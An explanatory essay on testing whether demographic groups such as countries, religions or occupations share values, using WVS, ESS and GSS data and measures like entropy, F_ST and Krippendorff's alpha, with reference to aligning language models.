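# Which demographic groups agree on values, and how to test whether the groupings hold across populations

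## What it means for a demographic group to share a value

A demographic group is a set of people who share a recorded characteristic, such as an age bracket, an occupation, a religion or a country of residence. Sociologists and pollsters have long used such groups to describe what people think. AI developers have more recently begun to use them because people disagree about what is valuable, and developers want large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to behave in line with what people value.

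In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe value alignment as trying to understand the values behind users' preferences, represent them robustly and use them to steer an AI system's behaviour. They also consider values "neither fixed nor universal". If they are right, a developer cannot simply align a model with human values, because someone has to decide which people's values to use.

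The usual shortcut is to treat the people of a country as sharing values. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting the company's products to local markets, lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" alongside local languages and local laws. Researchers often take a blunter approach, telling the model to "answer like a Japanese person", an example from *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), or training it on material from one region. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" give answers close to those of Catholic Europe. Naming another country looks like the obvious correction, but it only makes sense to ask for a Japanese person's answer if Japanese people, as a group, would give a particular one. Most of the evidence on whether they would comes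 from surveys.

### Value questions and the surveys that ask them

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers read out the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." Respondents answer strongly agree (recorded as 1), agree (2), disagree (3) or strongly disagree (4). The questionnaire also has codes for "don't know" and for refusals, but interviewers are not allowed to offer these aloud. In questions with other formats, respondents say how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in their lives, or rate their satisfaction with life on a scale from 1 to 10.

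Zhu and colleagues use sixteen questions from the survey, which they call value questions, but in their table they label only seven as values or principles. The other nine ask about opinions, such as confidence in the police, or perceptions, such as how happy the respondent is. Two people who both report being happy have not agreed about anything. This loose use of "value" is common in the literature, so it helps to check the question before accepting that a group "shares a value".

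The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and national teams repeat it roughly every five years. Wave 7 covers 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page from GESIS, the German social science archive. The World Values Survey dataset record lists a minimum effective sample of 1,200 adults for most countries and 1,000 for those with under two million people. American fieldwork took place in spring 2017 and Indian fieldwork in June 2023, so comparing Americans with Indians in Wave 7 means comparing answers given six years apart. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*.

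The European Social Survey has run since 2001 and interviews a newly selected sample in each country every two years, typically around 1,500 people aged 15 and over. Every round includes a 21-item scale by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Each item briefly describes an imaginary person, and respondents say how much that person is like them.

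Schwartz's theory implies that a group shares a value when its members give it a similar place in their order of priorities. In an introduction to the European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023), a booklet of research findings, he writes that everyone recognises the same ten values but that people differ in how important they consider each one. The values form a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart, so someone who gives great weight to security will tend to give less to stimulation.

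The third survey, the General Social Survey (GSS), covers only the United States. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, has interviewed nationally representative samples of adults since 1972 on subjects that include civil liberties, morality and national spending priorities, according to its *About the GSS*. Because every respondent lives in the same country, a difference between groups in the GSS cannot be a difference between nations.

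### Consensus and separation

Survey respondents report facts about themselves as well as their opinions. Each type of fact, such as age, sex, education, occupation, income or religion, is an *attribute*. A *profile* combines several attributes to pick out a narrower group, such as married, retired, low-income Catholic women in Brazil. Researchers have some freedom in where they divide an attribute, and different cutoffs produce different groups. For instance, Zhu and colleagues merge the ten steps of the WVS income question into three brackets, so "low-income" in their profiles means the bottom three steps.

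Once the groups are fixed, we can test for *consensus*, which is whether the members of a group agree with one another on a question, and *separation*, which is whether groups that differ in some attribute also answer differently from one another. Neither implies the other, but people often confuse them, because a phrase like "the old and the young have different values" suggests both that the generations differ and that the members of each generation agree.

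Invented figures make this plain. Suppose that 100 people in each of four occupations answer the question about making their parents proud.

| Group | Strongly agree (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Strongly disagree (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Drivers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Nurses | 3 | 94 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Teachers | 2 | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

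Bakers and drivers differ by a full step on a four-step scale, which is a large gap in survey research. The two groups are separated, but neither has a consensus. Both have members at every point on the scale, and fewer than half of either group chose any single answer. Nearly all nurses and teachers chose "agree", so each of these groups has a strong consensus. But they are not separated from each other, so knowing whether someone is a nurse or a teacher doesn't help predict their answer.

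In the last column, bakers, nurses and teachers all average 2.0, even though the bakers disagree among themselves and the other two groups do not. Consensus therefore needs a separate measure that accounts for how the answers are spread across the options.

Real surveys contain the same patterns. In the ESS booklet, van Houwelingen, Iedema and Dekker look at the statement that gays and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Almost everyone in the Netherlands and Sweden agrees with it, so each country has a consensus and the two barely differ. More than half of Hungarians disagree, so Hungary differs greatly from both. But Hungarians may not have a consensus of their own, because "more than half" could leave a large minority with another answer.

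Whether a country has a consensus also depends on what people there are asked to judge. In one WVS question, respondents choose up to five especially important qualities from a list of eleven that children can learn at home. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* reports that 53% of respondents in Great Britain chose independence and 48% chose hard work. Because the British split almost evenly on both qualities, a model instructed to answer like a British person has no single British answer to give on either. The same public may well be close to unanimous on another question. The claim that a group "shares values" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the question on which the group agrees.

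If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the country has no consensus, but it may contain two communities that each have one. Researchers can check for this with *cultural consensus theory*, a method from anthropology that uses the pattern of agreement among respondents to judge whether they all draw on one set of answers or on several. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the method to language models and sorts countries into single-culture and multi-culture ones. In a multi-culture country, the natural next step is to look for the attribute, perhaps religion or education, that distinguishes the communities.

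A developer who wants to give each group its own answer needs consensus within each group, so that one answer can represent its members, and separation between groups, because otherwise the same answer would serve them all. If nearly everybody everywhere calls family very important, for example, then nearly every group has a consensus on family, but no attribute explains it.

### The ecological fallacy

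The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of treating a group's average as a description of each member. The bakers' average of 2.0 corresponds to the answer "agree", but only 30 bakers in 100 gave that answer. People can make the same mistake when comparing groups. Bakers agree more than drivers on average, but if one baker and one driver are drawn at random, the baker will agree more strongly only 65% of the time. The two will give the same answer 20% of the time, and the driver will agree more strongly the remaining 15%. Even with a gap this wide, someone who assumed from the averages that the baker agrees more strongly would be wrong about roughly one pair in three.

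A related mistake is to assume that a link between two characteristics across groups also holds among individuals. The classic treatment is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 2009), first published in 1950. Robinson, a sociologist, compared American states and found that those with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.53 by Robinson's calculation and −0.46 after a later correction to the data. Yet immigrants were less literate than other people. The state correlation was negative because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

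Something similar happens with religion and life satisfaction. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology articles that relied on national data, cites a correlation of −0.50 between the religiosity of nations and their satisfaction with life. Among individuals, however, reviews that pool many studies find that more religious people tend to be more satisfied. Both results can hold because the first compares countries and the second compares people. A model that had picked up only the national pattern and applied it to a religious user would therefore get the direction of the relationship wrong.

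Averages are still useful for comparing groups, as when a government wants to know whether support for a policy is higher in one region than in another. They become a problem when they are treated as facts about an individual user, which is normally how a chatbot has to use them.

### From survey answers to alignment signals

An *alignment signal* is data on human judgements that developers use to train a model or to score its behaviour. Survey answers can serve as one, though the surveys' designers had other purposes in mind.

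A developer can train a model on survey answers by giving it a question and a description of a respondent, then rewarding it for choosing the option that such respondents chose. Zhu and colleagues do this with profiles of eleven attributes. Because the target is a single option, it loses very little information about the nurses in the table, but even the bakers' most popular answer, "strongly agree", leaves out the 60 bakers who did not choose it.

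A developer can also put the demographic information in the prompt without changing the model's training. The simplest version is "Answer like a Japanese person", and a fuller one might specify age, income and religion. This requires no survey answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* points out that the method assumes the model has already learned which values go with which attributes, and that the right prompt will bring this out. The paper instead proposes using the survey data directly to construct a synthetic population whose members differ in their values as the real respondents do.

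Finally, survey answers can be used to measure how closely a model's answers match a group's. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put ESS questions to ten commercial models, twenty times each, and compared each model's most frequent answer with every respondent's answer. The score for one person and one question is 1 − d/n, where d is the distance between the two answers and n is the number of answer options. If the model says "agree" (2) and the respondent says "strongly disagree" (4) on a four-option question, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A group's score is the average over its members.

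Wightman and colleagues compare the model with individual people rather than with the group's average, and this choice matters a good deal. According to *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), existing work on cultural alignment checks whether the model's averages match those of a demographic group, but not whether the model has reduced the variety within the group to one prototype. Suppose a model always answers "agree" on behalf of bakers. Its average is 2.0, the same as theirs, although 70 bakers in 100 gave a different answer. Under Wightman and colleagues' person-by-person scoring, the same model gets 0.80 for the bakers and 0.985 for the nurses.

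The second measure also has a limitation, because disagreement within a group limits how high any single answer can score. The bakers, for example, disagree so much that no single answer could score above 0.80 with them. A low score for a group may therefore mean that the model's answers differ from its members' views, or only that the members differ from each other, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

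A question's wording can also change between the interview and the model. For the WVS question on children's qualities, interviewers are explicitly told to show the whole list and let the respondent name up to five, not to ask for a yes or no on each. Zhu and colleagues use two of these qualities to test their models and turn each into a separate yes-or-no question. A parent who would have put independence sixth counts in the survey as not having mentioned it, but might well have said yes if asked directly whether it is especially important.

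## Measuring agreement within groups and ranking attributes

Researchers have several ways to measure how widely a group's answers spread, and two of them can give different verdicts on the same group.

### Measures of consensus

*Shannon entropy* comes from information theory. If p is the share of a group that gives a particular answer, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the answers and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer. It reaches its maximum, log₂ k for a question with k answers, when the group splits evenly across them, so the ceiling is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 2 bits for a four-option one. The bakers, who split 40, 30, 20 and 10, have an entropy of 1.85 bits. The nurses, nearly all of whom chose "agree", have 0.39.

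Because the ceiling varies, entropies are hard to compare across questions. Zhu and colleagues train only on profiles with an entropy of zero, a condition that any profile with one member meets. They report that nearly half of the WVS questions have an entropy above 1.0 in the United States, which they take as a sign of widespread disagreement within the country. They also describe a question with an entropy of 1.09 as close to an even split, which fits three answer options and natural logarithms, where the ceiling is ln 3, or 1.10. On that scale, a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 0.69 even if the country splits evenly. A ten-step question reaches 1.10 if everybody picks 7, 8 or 9 in equal numbers, though most people would call that country fairly united. Dividing each entropy by its ceiling at least puts all the questions on a scale from 0 to 1.

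*Fractionalisation*, which is easier to picture, is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group give different answers. It equals 1 − Σp². For the bakers that is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70, and for the nurses it is 0.11. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, average it over many survey questions to compare countries' cultural diversity. Its maximum, 1 − 1/k, also rises with the number of possible answers, k, so it tends to be higher for questions with more answers, as Desmet and colleagues found. It usually ranks groups much as entropy does, though rare answers raise entropy more.

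Neither measure takes into account the order of the answer options. If half of a group answers "strongly agree" and the other half answers "agree", the group's entropy is 1 bit and its fractionalisation is 0.50. Both numbers stay the same if the second half switches to "strongly disagree", even though the group has gone from near agreement to a split between opposite ends of the scale.

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk devised an *agreement index*, A, for ordered scales. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, explains how to compute it. The method slices the distribution of answers into flat layers, scores each layer, and averages the scores with more weight for layers that contain more people. The 100 bakers yield four layers:

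| Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A layer that covers every option scores 0 and a layer that covers only one scores 1. The weighted average for the bakers is 0.33. Gaps lower a layer's score. In Ruedin's seven-point example, a layer with people at positions 3 and 5 but not 4 scores 0.47, whereas a layer with people at two neighbouring positions would score 0.83. The whole index ranges from −1, when a group splits evenly between the two extremes, to 1, when everyone chooses the same option. It is 0 when the group spreads evenly over all the options.

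| Group | Entropy (maximum 2) | Fractionalisation (maximum 0.75) | Agreement index A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 1.85 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Nurses | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Half strongly agree, half agree | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Half strongly agree, half strongly disagree | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The group split between the extremes scores as more united than the bakers on entropy and fractionalisation, but as divided as a group can be on the agreement index. The index is the better guide here for a developer who wants one answer to represent everybody, because any answer will be badly wrong for half of the group.

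As Ruedin points out, the index needs at least three answer options, so it does not work for yes-or-no questions. It also does not show which answer people agree on. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, the group scores 1, whether that answer is "agree" or "disagree".

### Measures of separation

To measure separation, researchers compare the disagreement inside groups with the disagreement in the whole population. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. Half of the combined population says yes, so total fractionalisation is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50. Within each group it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. *F_ST*, an index that Desmet and colleagues borrow from population genetics, is then

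F_ST = 1 − (within-group fractionalisation ÷ total fractionalisation) = 1 − 0.48/0.50 = 0.04.

When the groups differ in size, the within-group figure is an average weighted by group size. In this example, 4% of the disagreement is between the groups and 96% is within them. The entropy within each group is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, so there is almost no consensus in either group, even though the 20-point gap between them is large enough to headline a polling report. Two people give the same answer 52% of the time if they are from the same group and 48% of the time if they are from different groups.

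The same gap would be statistically significant with 100 people in each group, since a gap this wide would arise by chance in only about one sample in 200. Significance depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference, so it is a poor guide to how much a group's members have in common. Desmet and colleagues tested whether ethnicity helps predict survey answers within countries and found a significant link for 43% of questions, where chance alone would give 5%. Yet the average F_ST between ethnic groups was only 1.2%.

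A small F_ST can still matter for a society. Desmet and colleagues also found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more, even though the overlap was slight everywhere. But group membership doesn't explain the other 98 or 99% of the disagreement, so a chatbot can infer little about one user's answer from the user's group.

F_ST is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much people disagree overall. If 99% of one group and 91% of another say yes, F_ST is 0.03, close to the 0.04 of the 60–40 example, even though both of these groups have a strong consensus and neither of the 60–40 groups does.

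F_ST can also understate separation when a question has several answers. Desmet and colleagues imagine two ethnic groups of equal size and a question with answers a, b, c and d. If 90% of one group choose b and 10% choose a, while the other group does the reverse, F_ST is 0.64. If instead one group splits evenly between a and b and the other splits evenly between c and d, the groups share no answers, but F_ST falls to 0.33 because each group disagrees more internally.

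An index based on the chi-squared statistic avoids this problem. It compares each group's distribution of answers with the whole population's, and gives 0.64 when the groups share two answers and 1 when they share none. For questions with two answers, it equals F_ST. Desmet and colleagues calculated both indices for 76 countries and found a correlation of 0.98 between them, so the problem seldom changes which countries rank high or low. They also mention an entropy-based alternative, *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing people's group reduces uncertainty about their answers. In the 60–40 example, it is only 0.03 bits.

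For numerical scores, researchers more often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The bakers average 2.0 and the drivers 3.0, and the variance within each group is 1.0. Each average is 0.5 from the overall average of 2.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.5² = 0.25 and the ICC is 0.25/(0.25 + 1.0) = 0.20. The F_ST for the same two groups is only 0.07, because F_ST does not depend on how far apart two answers are.

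The comparison between bakers and nurses gives the opposite result. Both groups average 2.0, so the ICC is zero, but F_ST is 0.26 because the nurses' answers are concentrated on one option and the bakers' are more spread out. Comparing an ICC from one study with an F_ST from another therefore can't show which groups are further apart. Even two ICCs may not be comparable. Some formulas treat the groups as a sample from a larger set, and these give about 0.08 instead of 0.04 for the 60–40 example when the groups are large.

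*Krippendorff's alpha* has a different origin. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it to check whether people who classify texts agree well enough for anyone to trust their data. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among people judging the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. In his simplest example, two judges named Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so Dₒ is 0.40. Of their twenty marks, fourteen are 0 and six are 1, and two marks drawn at random from those twenty would differ 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, but that is hardly better than chance.

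Alpha can take into account the order of values and the distance between them. For one set of ratings by four observers on a five-value scale, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers. The version for numbers is closely related to the ICC. The article *krippendorffsalpha*, which describes a software package of that name, derives this version by rewriting a ratio of variances in terms of differences between pairs of ratings.

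A researcher can apply alpha to a demographic group by treating its members as judges and a set of questions, or of chatbot answers, as the items. Alpha is high if members agree on which items deserve a high rating and which a low one, and the researcher can then compare agreement within a group to agreement across groups. But alpha can be zero even when a group agrees almost perfectly. Suppose 95% of a group says yes to each of ten questions. Two members disagree on any one question 9.5% of the time, and two answers drawn from different questions also differ 9.5% of the time, so observed disagreement equals expected disagreement and alpha is zero. Zero is the right result for coders of texts, because their data would contain no information about the texts, but it is misleading in a study of shared values.

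### Ways of ranking attributes

The simplest way to rank attributes is to group the same respondents by each attribute in turn and compare what share of the variance lies between groups. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) did this for attributes including country, occupation, education and age. They used results pooled from 558 studies of four work-related values proposed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede.

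Taras and colleagues analyze averages of whole samples, not data from individual people. Averaging removes the disagreement inside each sample, which tends to raise the share of variance between groups. They find that country accounts for about 16 to 21% of the variance, but they also cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% for survey responses. Shares calculated from individual data are better suited to questions about individuals.

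A newer method uses a *random forest*, a prediction technique built from many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits respondents into two branches, perhaps by religion first and then by income, each time using the split that makes the answers within the branches most alike. How mixed the answers are is usually measured by *Gini impurity*, which is the same quantity as fractionalisation. The software fits each tree to a different random sample of respondents and considers only a random subset of attributes at each split. An attribute's *impurity importance* is the total reduction in impurity from splits on that attribute across the forest. Zhu and colleagues used this measure to find that religion, income or occupation matters more than country in predicting some values.

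A forest can detect how attributes work in combination. For example, religion might matter a lot among older people and very little among the young, and comparing attributes one at a time would average the two effects. However, impurity importance describes how well the trees fit the same people used to build them, and a flexible method can always find patterns in noise.

To fix this, researchers fit a model to some of the respondents, predict the answers of the others, and count how many more answers they get right when they know the attribute. In the 60–40 example, a guesser who doesn't know a person's group can get no more than 50% right, but one who does can guess "yes" for one group and "no" for the other and get 60% right.

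*Permutation importance* applies this idea to random forests. Each tree makes predictions for the respondents left out of its training sample. The software then shuffles one attribute, such as income, among those respondents and predicts again. The loss of accuracy measures that attribute's importance.

Accuracy also misses some differences, because knowing the group improves it only when groups differ in their most common answer. If 90% of one group and 60% of another say yes, the best guess is "yes" for both, so knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy. Yet F_ST is 0.12, three times its value in the 60–40 example, where knowing the group added ten percentage points to accuracy. To count differences that don't change the most common answer, researchers have to score the predicted probabilities instead of the single best guess.

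An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. After training, Zhu and colleagues' main model correctly predicted 48.6% of the answers for profiles it had not seen, against 48.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models received the same eleven attributes, so the comparison does not show how much the attributes contribute. Measuring that would require the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, or of guessing from country alone. The model did much worse on questions with higher entropy, where respondents agreed less (a correlation of −0.857).

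### Attributes with many categories

Taras and colleagues sorted their data into 32 countries and regions but only seven occupations, and they concede that this gave country an "unfair advantage". Using more groups raises the share of variance that lies between groups, even if the groups are meaningless. When N data points are randomly assigned to k groups, the expected share is (k − 1)/(N − 1). With 200 data points, that is 3% for seven groups and 16% for 32.

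Taras and colleagues correct for this with the *F-statistic*, which divides the variation between groups by k − 1 and the variation within groups by N − k, then takes the ratio of the first to the second. For masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing achievement and competition over care and quality of life, country accounts for 18.5% of the variance and occupation for 12.8%. But the F-statistic is 6.2 for country and 18.3 for occupation, so they conclude that occupation is the more meaningful grouping.

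The F-statistic does not support that conclusion. Dividing by the number of groups removes the part due to chance, but it also turns a total into an average per group, so an attribute with few categories can have the higher F while explaining less of the variation. The published figures imply between roughly 750 and 900 data points, if the shares are simple ratios of the variation between groups to the total. With that many, country would explain about 3.5% of the variation by chance, and occupation less than 1%. After a standard adjustment for this, country still explains more of the variation in this value than occupation does, about 15% compared with 12%, though occupation's share is remarkably high for an attribute with seven categories.

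Having few categories can also limit an attribute's F_ST. Suppose a population spreads evenly over the ten answers to a question, with every man choosing from 1 to 5 and every woman from 6 to 10. No man and woman give the same answer, but each sex still spreads over five answers, so within-group fractionalisation is 0.80 against a total of 0.90, and F_ST is only 0.11. An attribute with ten groups could reach 1 on the same question if everyone within each group gave the same answer.

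For attributes such as age, researchers choose the number of categories themselves. Taras and colleagues used about nine age bands and warn that dividing age or education differently could give very different results. A ranking that puts age below religion may therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the age bands.

Random forests have a subtle version of this problem. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulation, none of the predictors was related to the outcome, so an unbiased measure would have scored them equally. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories.

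They then made the two-category predictor informative, so that the outcome had a 30% chance in one category and a 70% chance in the other. Impurity importance still failed to pick it out, because predictors with more categories give a tree more splits to try, and with enough attempts some split will look good by luck. There is only one way to divide two categories into two branches, but there are seven ways to divide four and 524,287 ways to divide twenty.

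Permutation importance works better, but not perfectly. Strobl and colleagues found that uninformative predictors scored about zero on average, as they should, but scores for predictors with many categories varied widely between runs, so an uninformative one could rank first in a single analysis. When the informative predictor had only a weak effect, standard software ranked it first in 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five predictors at random. Strobl and colleagues propose choosing each attribute in a tree with a significance test that accounts for its number of categories, and sampling cases without replacement. With these changes, the informative predictor ranked first in 37% of runs when its effect was weak and 99% when it was strong.

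Zhu and colleagues used impurity importance, so this bias could affect their ranking, but it probably does not explain their main finding. Country has at least as many categories as most of the other attributes, so the bias should have raised its score, yet religion and income sometimes outranked it. The order among the other attributes is less certain, because occupation and religion have more categories than sex or parenthood and would tend to score higher even if they predicted nothing.

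### Correlated attributes

People with more education tend to earn more, so education predicts part of what income predicts. Each ranking method divides the credit for that shared part differently.

Two different rankings of attributes can both be correct for the same data. Suppose that education alone explains 6% of the variance in some answer, income alone also explains 6%, and the two together explain 8%. Age, which is unrelated to either, explains 3%. If a researcher considers each attribute separately, education and income rank above age. If the researcher instead measures how much explained variance is lost when each attribute is dropped from a model containing all three, age ranks first. Dropping age loses 3%, while dropping either education or income loses only 2%, because the other explains most of the same variance.

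The loss from dropping an attribute is its *partial R²*. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) calculated it for 11 attributes and 76 questions in the GSS, and compared it with F_ST calculated one attribute at a time. Together, the 11 attributes explained only about 11 to 15% of the variance, depending on the year. Age, education, family income, political party, region and religion scored fairly high by both methods, so overlap between attributes did not overturn the ranking as it does in the invented example.

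Random forests can also overstate an attribute's importance when it is correlated with attributes that do have an effect. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues showed this a year after their first paper, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, using simulated data with twelve predictors. Four of the predictors were strongly correlated with one another, and one of those four had no effect of its own. When several predictors were available for a split, the trees used that one for their first split more often than they used uncorrelated predictors with strong effects.

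Strobl and colleagues solve this by shuffling an attribute only among people who are alike on the attributes correlated with it. To test income, for instance, the software would swap incomes only among people with similar education. If accuracy doesn't fall, income added no information beyond education. They compare this with a study in which hospitals with more surgical complications also had more deaths, but the link disappeared when researchers compared equally ill patients.

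Whether to use such a *conditional* measure depends on what a developer knows about users. If the developer knows only a user's country, what matters is how well country predicts answers by itself, including through its correlation with religion and language. If the developer also knows the user's religion, language and income, what matters is how much country improves the prediction. Zhu and colleagues' profiles contain country, language and religion together. Once a tree has split on language or religion, country adds less to the predictions, which may be one reason that country ranked lower for some values than its reputation would suggest.

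Overlap can also come from how researchers record data. Taras and colleagues found that socio-economic status performed much like occupation, but they explain that they had largely inferred people's status from their occupation, so the two results are nearly the same result.

### Attributes that are themselves values

If a researcher defines a group as everyone who calls religion very important in their life, its members' answers about the importance of religion will have zero entropy. This perfect agreement is uninformative because those answers define the group. Some ordinary demographic attributes have nearly the same problem. People who report no religious affiliation mostly do so because religion matters little to them, so affiliation is bound to predict answers about the importance of religion.

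In the GSS data, Desmet and Wacziarg found that F_ST tended to be high on questions about religious affiliation and behaviour, and religion is also one of the attributes they use to group people. Zhu and colleagues likewise include religion in their profiles and test their models on religious values, among others. Some of religion's lead over country may therefore come from using religion both to define the groups and to measure their values. Researchers can check this by leaving out the religious questions and ranking the attributes again. If religion still predicts views on taxes or trust in strangers, the result is more informative about what religious groups share.

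Political party raises the same difficulty, because people can choose a party to fit their opinions. Desmet and Wacziarg found that differences between supporters of the American parties grew sharply after 2000, but they caution that this need not mean anyone's values changed. For example, as conservative Democrats in the South moved to the Republican Party, each party became more uniform and the gap between them widened, even if those voters kept the same views.

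Party and religion are still useful for prediction. If a user mentions being a Republican, a model can reasonably predict certain views on gun laws. But people may choose a party or religion that matches their values, which weakens the claim that membership explains those values. Age and place of birth are safer, since nobody chooses them to match an opinion. Occupation falls somewhere in between, since some people may become nurses because they care about helping others. Researchers can partly address this problem by using an attribute fixed before the opinion formed, such as the religion a person grew up in instead of their current one.

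### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do the members of a group give the same answer? | Entropy or fractionalisation, relative to its ceiling |
| Are their answers close together on an ordered scale? | Van der Eijk's agreement index |
| Do they agree on which of many items deserve a higher rating? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Do groups choose different answers? | F_ST, or the chi-squared index if there are many answers |
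| Do groups have different average scores? | ICC |
| How much does an attribute predict if nothing else is known? | Accuracy gained on held-out people, one attribute at a time |
| How much does it add to the other attributes? | Partial R² or conditional permutation importance |

Taras and colleagues would treat a country as a culture only if it showed both consensus (agreement within the country) and separation (difference from other countries). Dividing a population into smaller groups makes each group more uniform but also produces many groups that resemble one another, so increasing consensus can reduce separation.

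Rankings compare attributes only by how much they separate people, so even the top attribute may separate them very little and define groups whose members often disagree. In Desmet and Wacziarg's data, two randomly chosen Americans give different answers to the average question about 49% of the time. Education has one of the highest F_ST values of the eleven attributes, but all eleven values are only around 1 to 3%. Even at 3%, two Americans with the same level of education would still give different answers about 48% of the time.

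## Which attributes predict answers in general value surveys

A person's age, sex, education and household income reveal very little about their values. Desmet and colleagues tested this using the combined data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study from 1981 to 2008. They used data from 76 countries and 941 questions on subjects such as family, work, religion and politics. For each question in each country where it was asked, they fitted an equation that predicts people's answers from those four attributes. On average, the equations explained 2.7% of the variance in the answers. Adding ethnicity raised the average to 4.1%.

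More attributes explain more of the variation in answers. The 11 that Desmet and Wacziarg used for the United States, which include religion and political party, together explain an average of 13.5%. Dropping religion lowers that by 1.3 percentage points, dropping education or party lowers it by 1.1, and dropping race lowers it by only 0.2. The 11 separate reductions add up to about 9 points, and the rest of the 13.5 comes from overlap between attributes.

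Among these weak predictors, researchers disagree most about country, the attribute that developers use most often.

### Country

In data on individual people, country predicts answers fairly well. When Desmet and colleagues treated whole countries as the groups, F_ST was 7.4%, about six times the average for ethnic groups within a country. Even in India, where ethnic groups differ most, F_ST between them was below 7.4%. Among the American attributes, education has the highest long-run average, at 2.4%. The comparison between country and education is rough because the two studies used different questions, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

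With about 1,500 respondents per country, randomly assigned groups would produce an F_ST of less than 0.1%, so the large number of countries doesn't explain the result either. Desmet and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 150 pairs of neighbouring countries, which found 8%, so the figure doesn't depend on comparing distant societies.

Still, country accounts for only 7.4% of the disagreement, so most of it is within countries. Two people from the same country give different answers to the average question 53% of the time, while two people drawn from all the countries together would do so around 57% of the time.

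Hofstede's data lead to much the same conclusion. He surveyed information technology employees, which kept occupation and education similar across countries, and reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in their answers. Taras and colleagues cite a later re-analysis by Gerhart and Fang, who put the share between 1% and 7% for the questions Hofstede used to measure culture.

Countries also differ in how much their own people agree. Two randomly chosen Jordanians give different answers to the average question 43% of the time, the lowest rate among the 76 countries, while two Zambians do so 60% of the time, the highest. Desmet and colleagues found less disagreement in countries with a larger share of Muslims (a correlation of −0.60) and more in democracies (0.59) and in richer countries (0.38). Some of the agreement in undemocratic countries may come from people being cautious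 in front of an interviewer. If we take the figures at face value, "answer like a Jordanian" seems to be a better-defined instruction than "answer like a Zambian", though neither country is close to a consensus on most questions.

For broad value priorities, country matters less than its reputation suggests. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how far priorities vary between countries and how far people within a country share them. To avoid depending on one questionnaire, they used three sets of data:

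- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who completed the Schwartz Value Survey
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, who completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries, who answered the World Values Survey

They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, which they take to refute strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere largely agreed in giving high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness (being close to other people) and competence. This resembles the case of the nurses and teachers, where the members of each group agree with one another and the two groups barely differ.

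Only conformity values showed a pattern that would make them good candidates for measuring culture as something a society shares. If that is right, developers have a stronger case for adapting a model to different countries on questions about obedience and social rules than on questions about whether friendship or freedom matters.

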